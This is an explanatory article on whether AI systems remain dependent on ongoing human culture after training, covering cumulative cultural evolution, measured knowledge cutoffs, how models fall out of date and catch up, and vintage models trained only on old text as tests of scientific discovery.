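# Do AI systems stay dependent on ongoing human culture after training?

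## What does it mean for an AI system to depend on human culture?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. After a model's training data end, people continue to publish results, revise laws, invent slang and change their minds about what is worth having. It is an open question whether AI systems need that continuing activity or can replace it with their own reasoning, experiments and exchanges with one another. Developers care about the answer because they have to find training data for the next model. It also matters for safety because, according to one argument, a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with what people want of it) would still need human information and would therefore spare humanity.

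An AI system depends on human culture, in the informational sense used here, if it needs what people know, judge or newly produce. It may also need people to run power stations and chip factories, but it could have either need without the other. For example, robots could take over the factories while people remained the only source of some kind of knowledge.

### The ratchet

Cumulative culture is knowledge and practice that each generation inherits, improves and passes on, until it exceeds what one person could invent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain why human traditions grow more complex while those of other animals mostly don't. The process is usually compared to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way, because people adopt each improvement and keep it until someone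 adds another. In *Human Culture in Evolutionary Perspective*, Tomasello (2010) credits teaching and conformity with keeping improvements from being lost. Other apes also learn from one another, but mostly things that a single animal could work out. For example, captive gorillas given nettles by researchers handled them much as wild gorillas do, though some had almost no relevant experience.

The Inuit bow is a good example of something a single person could hardly work out. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) explains that Inuit bowyers had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they could not make the long bow of dense, springy wood common elsewhere. A short bow has to bend more sharply, and thickening it for extra power makes it more likely to break. The Inuit made the limbs thin and wide and curved them backwards so that the strung bow stored more energy. Because their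 materials withstand squeezing better than stretching, they also lashed a web of woven sinew along the side that stretches. Archers in other regions glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that would hold in the cold and damp.

One group's loss of the bow is better evidence than the bow's design. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found people without bows, kayaks or the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. The Polar Inuit remembered these tools but could not make them. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the know-how, and the group adopted the tools at once. So for about forty years, people with ordinary human brains, a pressing need for the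 bow and a memory of what it looked like failed to reconstruct it. This is a single small group after a disaster, and much of the story rests on explorers' accounts, so it can't prove that no individual could ever invent the bow. But it does count against the view that cleverness alone keeps people alive in the Arctic.

### Why this matters for machines

The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker hold that humans succeed through "improvisational intelligence". In their view, people reason about cause and effect, invent what they need on the spot, and use culture mainly to share the work of inventing. Boyd and colleagues disagree, and the same dispute applies to AI. If Pinker's side is right, a system with enough reasoning power could continue from where the human record stops. If Boyd and colleagues are right, reasoning power was never the main cause of human success, and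 a very clever machine with a copy of the record might still lack whatever made the record grow.

Comparisons with apes provide some evidence for the second position. Tomasello's team gave cognitive tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, and the children did better only in social learning, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* But the study didn't test human adults, whose reasoning could still play a large role.

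Copying alone does not help a population much either, as simple algebra shows. Suppose that the right behaviour brings a benefit *b*, and that the effort of finding it reduces this benefit by *c*. Someone who works it out alone gets *b* − *c*. An imitator avoids that effort but benefits only with probability *q*, the chance that the copied behaviour still suits the environment, and so gets *qb* on average. While imitators are few, *q* is close to 1, so they do better and copying spreads. As people increasingly copy other copiers, their information becomes outdated and *q* falls until *qb* = *b* − *c*. The population then does no better on average than one in which nobody copies. Boyd and colleagues argue that copying must help a population produce new knowledge to avoid this result, for instance by letting each bowyer start from a good bow and experiment with changes. A language model that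 only copied would be in the imitator's position. It would be useful and avoid the effort of discovery, but it would rely on others who were still learning directly from the world.

Researchers disagree about how much people need to understand the practices they pass on. Joseph Henrich uses the example of cassava, a root that in some varieties contains dangerous amounts of cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Amazon process and boil it, which removes most of the poison, then let it sit for a few days, which removes the rest. The leftover poison does its harm slowly, so Henrich concluded that people keep up the last step out of faith in tradition. For *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the primary research, about the wait. She told them that it also gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. On either account,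 reasoning may have helped, but people had to make the bread and eat it for the recipe to improve.

### What a language model inherits

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. A token is the unit of text a model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 breaking "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each wrong prediction, and over trillions of tokens these adjustments come to capture grammar, facts, styles and patterns of argument.

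Post-training then shapes behaviour and skill. Developers supply examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or, more generally, from a verifier, which is anything that can accept or reject an output, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment, a person or another model. Developers can also use synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, in either stage.

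Pretraining gives a model a compressed version of the archive, the fixed body of human records that exists at a given date. The archive is what cumulative culture has produced so far, which is different from the process that produced it. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce that process to four steps: somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a model can do all four. The case of the Polar Inuit is only partly comparable, because they lost knowledge they already had, whereas an AI system cut off from people would keep its knowledge but might stop adding to it.

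### Three things an AI system might need

Whether an AI system depends on human culture after training depends on what people would be supplying. The easiest case is the archive of existing writing, because developers have already copied it. Models learn an enormous amount from past writers, but this alone doesn't make them depend on people continuing to write. The one complication is that the archive leaves out whatever nobody wrote down. A description of a finished kayak, for example, is not much help in building one.

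Fresh human data are the text, judgements, demonstrations and records of behaviour that people produce after a model's training data end. A model needs new records to learn last night's election result or the bug in last week's software, because no amount of reasoning from old text will reveal them. Some of these records come from people only because people were there to write them down, and a thermometer or a camera could have made them instead. Other facts are about people themselves, such as what they now want or what a word has come to mean, and people are the only source for those.

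An AI system may also depend on people to judge what is good or true, and how much it does so varies with its aim. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid without human input, so a system trying to prove theorems may need very few human judgements. But whether a joke is funny or an apology adequate depends at least partly on what people think of it, so a system trying to satisfy people needs their judgements for as long as their tastes keep changing.

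Any of these needs can be mild or severe, and arguments about AI often confuse the two. A model without recent news works worse for a user who asks about yesterday, but it could still discover something new in mathematics. The claim that a system *cannot advance* without people is much stronger, and evidence that fresh human data improve a model does not establish it. Testing that claim would require removing the data and seeing whether progress stops and fails to resume even after the system tries substitutes. The difference could be decisive for a misaligned AI, since a system that only works worse without people might accept the loss.

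"Advance" can mean either improving at a fixed task or finding new goals. In one experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, researchers flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a naive one. Over five such generations, the routes became shorter than those of control birds. This meets all four conditions for cumulative culture, yet the pigeons were only closing in on the best route to a fixed destination. Human culture also produces new goals. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) treat this open-endedness as what sets people apart. An AI system could keep improving at a fixed task without being open-ended in this way.

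### Do models only transmit, or can they add?

The best-known case for continuing dependence is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have accumulated. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They argue that such technologies are useful only because individuals perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write, which is also the lesson of the algebra above. They think that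 large models lack these capacities and that more data and computing power will not supply them.

It is hard to dispute that models get their content from people, but this doesn't show that models can't add anything, since every scientist also learned from other people first. The claim that they can't needs its own support, and it applies to particular systems at a particular time. Farrell and colleagues themselves allow that an artificial system could in principle seek the truth as people do. In March 2025 they judged that all artificial systems were very far from doing so, and that judgement is the part of their case that later results could most easily undermine.

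Farrell and Shalizi give a more technical reason in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They argue that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and that new situations are the rarest. This seems right about pretraining. It is less convincing about reinforcement learning, which can strengthen an action that a model hardly ever takes if the action earns a reward.

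Millière and Buckner argue that models can recite their training data but can also blend patterns from it into new outputs. People often innovate this way too. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, an Inuit hunter copies one man's bow and another man's way of plaiting sinew, and ends up with a better bow than anyone had before, although nobody invented anything. If recombination counts as innovation for the hunter, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count for a model, although the hunter also finds out whether the new bow shoots further.

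*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), by Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, is mainly concerned with that missing step. They agree that a fixed archive has limits. They argue that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted the outcome. That may be too strong, since theorists sometimes predict results before experiments show them. Louis de Broglie proposed in 1924 that matter has a wavelength, though it still took experiments with electrons, three years later, to confirm it. They propose that AI systems generate their own data by acting and observing what follows. A lone learner in a small, unchanging world soon settles into a routine and stops producing anything new, so they want many agents whose discoveries keep changing the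 problems that the others face. They think human culture grew in much this way and that machines might do the same, but they conceded in 2024 that no existing system of many agents had managed it.

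## What does a model miss after its training data end?

After training, developers keep a model's internal numbers, called its weights, fixed because retraining a large model from scratch whenever the news changes would cost too much. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data include little or no material. Developers usually publish a single cutoff for each model, but its knowledge ends at different times for different subjects.

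### Why the cutoff is blurred

People keep writing about an event for years. When developers collect training data, last month's events have had only a month of coverage, while older events also appear in retrospectives, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions drawn from daily news. Accuracy declined gradually in the months before the stated cutoff, probably because the training data contained too little recent news, and fell sharply after the cutoff. *NeoQA* (2025) ran a similar test using weekly news quizzes. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy dropped around March 2023, although its stated cutoff was December 2023.

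Old copies of web pages also blur the date when a model's training data end. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well several open models predicted each version. They used perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model should best predict the versions that most resemble its training data, so they took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

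For three models trained on an early open dataset called the Pile, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. The RedPajama models had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, even though their builders had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in their training data were versions from before 2023. Most of these older versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, because even a new snapshot contains many old pages. The software that developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

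Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often keep private, so later researchers have mostly asked models questions instead. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for sudden drops in the score. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts and looked for the month when accuracy first fell to its later, lower level.

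| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | mid-2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
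| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, possibly because later stages of training added only some newer material, so it has two dates. The two newest GPT models, by contrast, have knowledge from after their stated cutoffs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the release date is the only firm upper limit on a model's cutoff. Asking the model doesn't help either, since GPT-OSS-120B wrongly gave its own cutoff as September 2021.

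The months that Li and colleagues report mark the end of a decline in accuracy that may have started much earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall with facts from October 2025 and was lowest for those from June 2026. Its knowledge of market movements ran out in March 2026, of industries in June and of economic policy in August. The difference may arise because more outlets repeat a central bank's decision than a month's share prices.

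### What goes out of date

Particular events are the first thing a model misses. Li and colleagues asked models to recall the earnings per share of 50 large American companies. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the right figure 87% of the time when the company had reported before the model's knowledge began to fade, and 31% of the time when it had reported after the measured cutoff. The accuracy of an older control model fell by only about 9 percentage points on the same questions, so harder questions don't explain most of the drop.

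A model's knowledge of software goes out of date faster when the software changes often. According to *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), Python's standard library rarely changes its behaviour in a major way, while third-party libraries are much less stable. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of eight such libraries, in which 25% to 38% of the function calls that models wrote were to functions the maintainers had already marked for removal.

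Outdated laws and professional norms are more dangerous because they can still sound current. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model cited older, laxer American standards and did not mention that the level was now the European Union's limit, set in February 2024. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) also reports that models of the GPT-4o generation often gave outdated verdicts on medical treatments because older literature dominated their training data.

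A model may have learned a new fact and still not use it. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, so an address in Bình Dương, for example, is now in Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen's *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that had learned about the reform. But when a question about an old address gave no date, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. The likely reason is that text using the old provinces still outnumbers text using the new ones in the training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that training data also affected which year two open models treated as the present. That year moved forward when their developers switched to data with later dates.

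Word meanings change too, though there is less evidence on how quickly models fall behind these changes. A model whose data ended in 2015 could associate "Tik Tok" with a pop song but not with a video app. *Are LLMs Prescient?* suggests that outdated language, as well as missing facts, may contribute to the decline in performance on recent news.

Models seem to hold up much better when they reason about material in the question. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline in eight leading models on questions that a language model had generated from 26 months of research papers. Rephrasing older programming and Wikipedia questions also made a previously reported decline disappear. This second result is hard to interpret, because the rephrased questions may depend less on recent facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a vintage language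 model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, that still beats chance on modern tests of elementary science and common sense.

Li and colleagues also had models forecast earnings from supplied accounts and company guidance. Forecasts got worse for results published after the cutoff, but no more than the control's did. This is a limited test, because most of those quarters had begun before the cutoff. In another task, models sorted American shares and funds by their expected returns over the next month, and their performance after the cutoff did worsen relative to the control's. Some of their earlier success probably came from remembering what the market had done.

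### Ways to catch up

The easiest remedy is to give the model today's date. A computer clock can supply it without any new human writing. The date helps when the model already has the newer fact, but its placement matters. In a small follow-up test, Phan and Nguyen put the date in the developer's standing instructions and switched off step-by-step reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of answers. When the date was in the question itself and the models could reason, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

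The usual remedy for facts that the model lacks is search, or more generally retrieval. The system turns the question into a query, fetches documents and adds their text to the prompt. The model then answers from that text, with its weights unchanged. Retrieval still depends on people to record new facts. A system that looks up last night's council vote relies on a reporter who attended or a clerk who recorded it, so falling contributions to public sites could affect even models with excellent search.

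Retrieval can also fail when the documents exist. The system may not detect that a question is time-sensitive, or it may fetch old and new pages together. When Phan and Nguyen supplied passages from before and after the reform, small models without prior knowledge of it gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. Five models with that knowledge did so at most 5% of the time, though some of them were also larger.

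Developers can instead continue training the model on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six small open models, using web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and the average score across all six rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. General abilities hardly changed. Five models also improved on older news, probably because only 30–40% of the web addresses in the new snapshots had never appeared before, so the models were partly training on old pages again.

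It is less clear whether the models learned the events themselves. Öncel and colleagues also asked about pages published after the newest training data, and the models improved by an average of 0.028 on those questions too. Those answers could not have come from any article in the training data, so at least part of the improvement probably came from more recent background knowledge and better guessing. Continued training still requires someone to produce the newer pages, whose contents it puts in the weights instead of the prompt.

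A system can also learn while people are using it. It can save notes from one session and read them in the next, or its developers can make small changes to the weights as corrections arrive. Small changes work poorly for an event like the Vietnamese reform, which altered thousands of facts at once, because correcting one address does not guarantee that the model will get the others right. This kind of learning does not always need people. A user who says that an answer is wrong supplies fresh human data, but a program crash can also provide a correction with nobody watching.

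Tools do the most to remove people from the process. A system that reads a thermometer doesn't need anyone to write a weather report, though it may still need people to build and repair the thermometer. A live feed of share prices makes the financial reporter unnecessary, but the prices still come partly from people deciding what to buy and sell.

### Where a correction comes from

When software changes, an AI system can find out that its knowledge is outdated without a person noticing the mistake. One of the 270 changes that Ashik and colleagues collected concerns SciPy, a scientific library for Python. Its maintainers removed a function called `scipy.histogram` and told users to call `numpy.histogram` instead. A model with older training data may still write the old call. When the system runs the program, it fails with an error because the name doesn't exist. The error may not include the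 replacement, but the system can look for it in the maintainers' release notes or the library's code, or try likely alternatives until one works.

Written instructions helped the older models that Ashik and colleagues tested, but many of their programs still failed to run. Among programs in which the models tried to apply the change, 43% ran when the models had only a short description of it, and 66% ran when they had the full documentation.

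*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models using corrections from a machine. The models wrote in Rust, a language whose compiler (the software that turns code into a runnable program) checks code extensively before it runs. Each task was to write a small tool using a library function that had recently changed. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests in 43% of attempts unaided and in 85% when it received the compiler's error messages for up to 15 rounds. The other six models also improved by at least 33 percentage points, without anyone explaining the changes to them.

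A compiler can catch a wrong name or data type, but it can't check whether a valid program does what the user wanted. In another version of the experiment, the compiler also checked the code while the model was writing it. Every program by Opus 4.8 then compiled, but 13% still failed the tests.

Coding agents, which can run commands as well as write code, often look up information themselves. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) found that in 38–80% of attempts, depending on the setup, agents searched a library, opened its source code and searched again. But with minimal instructions, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna never looked at the library in 24% of attempts, and in another 24% they only listed its contents or checked its version.

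In the Rust experiment, the compiler produced its corrections by comparing the model's code with the current library. The system therefore didn't need a person to write a tutorial or answer questions on a forum, but it still depended on whoever had changed the library. If another AI system made such a change, the correction could reach the model with no person involved. The Vietnamese reform, however, happened because the National Assembly resolved to make Bình Dương part of Ho Chi Minh City, and an AI system could learn this only from people or from the records they made.

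## How far can a model get beyond the archive it learned from?

Unlike Vietnam's provincial borders, a law of nature doesn't depend on anyone's decision, and it holds whether or not anyone has written it down. Sometimes most of what a discoverer needs has already been published. When Albert Einstein finished general relativity, his theory of gravity, in November 1915, he had very few new measurements to go on, and much of the mathematics he used dated from the nineteenth century. A model trained on the same published work might in principle reach the same theory.

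Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. He was speaking at a public event at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, transcribed in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026). He meant this as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with every cognitive ability that people have. He said current systems clearly couldn't pass, and he thought one that could was still a few years away.

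### Why the date matters

A current model can derive general relativity, but it was trained on many textbooks that do the same. Its answer doesn't show how much came from reasoning and how much from memory, and telling it to ignore everything after 1911 doesn't remove that knowledge from its weights. A vintage model, trained only on text up to 1911, has no such memory unless later text slipped into its training data. If it produced the theory, that would be very strong evidence that a model can work out things from a fixed archive that the archive's authors didn't know. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might be too small or badly trained.

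The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that Einstein had his central idea, that acceleration mimics gravity, in 1907 while writing a review of relativity. He published it, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could have read it. He still had to find the mathematics that fitted the idea. In 1912 he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, and they soon had nearly the right equations, but they rejected them because of a mistake that took two more years to correct. A model could therefore pass Hassabis's test without coming up with the central idea itself. A 1906 cutoff would make the test much harder. However, Einstein published in German, and the best-known vintage models learn from English text, so they may not have seen the idea.

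### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (individual weights) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

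They first measured how improbable the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The measure, bits per byte, is closely related to perplexity and equals −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *B* is the description's length in bytes and the *p*ᵢ are again the token probabilities. At one bit per byte, the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰. The figure rose for events after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues saw a similar rise in their own vintage model, while a modern model's figure stayed flat, so the rise isn't just due to later events being harder to describe. But this is weak evidence about foresight, because the measure can't separate unexpected events from unfamiliar vocabulary. A sentence about a satellite launch could be improbable for either reason.

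A second test used Python, a programming language that the archive could not contain because it dates from around 1990. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the function that decodes it by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think the success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but with 100 attempts and the encoder as an example, a model could also produce the decoder by making small edits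 until one worked.

The most careful comparison is with what Levine and colleagues call a "modern twin", a model with the same design and the same amount of training compute that learned from recent web pages instead. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers attribute much of the remaining gap to differences in subject matter and poor scans. The software that converts scanned pages to text makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%.

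### How the future gets in

Although talkie's training data should end in 1930, it can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. It can also give a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can enter the data through misdated documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

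Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their 1913 model, TypewriterLM, which had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mislabelled as pre-1913. This is a particular problem for the Einstein test, because journals are where accounts of general relativity would appear.

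The leaks look rare. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about historical events and used an AI judge to grade the answers. Talkie showed real knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, but of only 53% of those before it, so the low leakage rate partly reflects how little these models can recall. Even one leaked article could be enough to invalidate a test of discovery.

Post-training also exposes vintage models to present-day influences. Levine and colleagues built talkie's first practice conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it for further training. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier, smaller version talked in listicles after this process. Levine and colleagues hope to use later vintage models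 as judges.

TypewriterLM's makers set a stricter rule, accepting a training answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked, and an AI judge helped to select the rest.

### Physics before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes how Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating lift. Once, the model answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses,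 which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation that light carries energy in packets.

Most of the attempts failed, and the model mainly imitated the style of old physics books. Even the good answer is less impressive than it looks, because it doesn't say that each packet's energy depends on the light's frequency, *E* = *h*ν, which is how Einstein explained the photoelectric effect. A reader who already knows the right theory can also pick one promising sentence out of many bad ones, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer it.

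*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that a model that makes good guesses will also make bad ones. It starts from a standard statistical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If *n*₁ of *n* observations are of things that turned up exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of something new is about *n*₁/*n*. A discovery is by definition absent from the training data, so a model can only find it among things it hasn't seen, which also include a vast number of falsehoods. The paper assumes that discoveries lie on a fairly small frontier of plausible conjectures, but even there it finds no clean separation between discoveries and hallucinations. If so, a model that never says anything false about the unseen will rarely discover anything, and the main task is to check a model's guesses.

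A model's fluency doesn't help anyone check its claims. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that used flawless grammar to explain the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin as a protocol for ritual jade. A Qing official couldn't have guessed what Bitcoin was either, but he could have said that he had never heard of it.

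### Small models and bad scans

The vintage models are too weak to show that frontier systems can't get beyond their archive. Luo and colleagues compared several of them with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, on multiple-choice questions from school science tests. GPT-1900 in the table is Hla's model. An event counts as recalled only if the model gave the right year and correct details.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Events before cutoff recalled |
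|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | not tested |

Hla's model does no better on the harder school questions than guessing, which gets about 25% when there are four options, so it isn't surprising that the model didn't invent quantum mechanics. The scores understate the vintage models' ability somewhat, because the tests use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54% but stayed well ahead.

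Frontier models know more even about the past than vintage models, which are trained only on text from the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests on how well models represent earlier periods, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 for period knowledge, while the conversational version of talkie, a vintage model, scored 22.6. Einstein had mastered the physics of his day before he changed it. No vintage model has come close to that mastery, so no one has yet run a fair version of Hassabis's test.

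It may be some time before it does. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026, but no larger talkie seems to have appeared by early December. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far below the current frontier, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed. Better scans, other languages and more reinforcement learning could all help. But a system with the reasoning power of a 2026 model and the knowledge of a 1911 physicist would probably need a training method that lets it learn much more from each page.

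### The missing jump

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a bigger model of the same kind would fail anyway. He divides reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when a physicist calculates Mercury's orbit from known equations. Induction finds a rule in many cases. Abduction invents a cause to explain something puzzling, which may have happened only once. Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but that it can't come up with those assumptions, a step Einstein called a jump from experience to axioms.

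Zahavy's evidence is the state of physics before 1915. Newton's theory of gravity was working extremely well. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed, which is why everything falls at the same rate, but nobody knew why this should be so. The only known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to correct, and adding a planet would have been the simpler fix. Deduction couldn't have produced Einstein's new axioms either, because it has to start from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein got them by imagining what a falling man would feel, and that language models can't do this because they have only words. The Decoder notes that he does think they can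 do ordinary abduction, the kind a doctor uses to match symptoms to a known disease. He proposes giving AI systems a world model, a simulated environment in which they can act and see what happens.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about induction. 张 describes a test by the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues, who gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model learned something about the systems, but it arrived at different laws of gravity for different systems, and all of those laws were wrong.

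The historical argument is weaker than it looks, though, because a theory can have problems even when its predictions are accurate. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while electric and magnetic effects travel through fields at a limited speed, and Zahavy himself says that this conflict prompted Einstein's work. He also thinks an AI system searching the literature could plausibly find such a contradiction. If developers rewarded a system for removing contradictions, it would have something to work on even when every prediction was correct. Choosing the right new axioms would still be very hard, but that wouldn't make the system "structurally incapable", to use Zahavy's phrase.

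The point about sensation is even less secure. Einstein said that words played no part in his thinking, but even if that is true, one person's report on his own mind doesn't show that the same ideas can't be reached another way. His lift thought experiment can be described in a few sentences, and a current system can write a simulation of it, run it and change the acceleration. That is much of what Zahavy wants from a world model. He also limits this proposal to the physical sciences, and AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics.

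### Worlds with other laws

Changing the laws of nature in a virtual world makes a frontier model's memory useless, so researchers can test the model without erasing that memory. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, tried this in June 2026. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system named Albert and five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. About five rules governed each world and produced behaviour that would be completely atypical on Earth. ARIA has kept the rules secret to keep them out of training data.

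Albert is a set of roles that a language model plays in turn. An explorer tries out the instruments. A theorist then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a director picks one, and a technician runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. When the records get too long, a chronicler condenses them.

With GPT-5.5 in these roles, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the causal world but only two in chemistry. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. Scores had risen a lot over the previous six months, and newer models may well do better.

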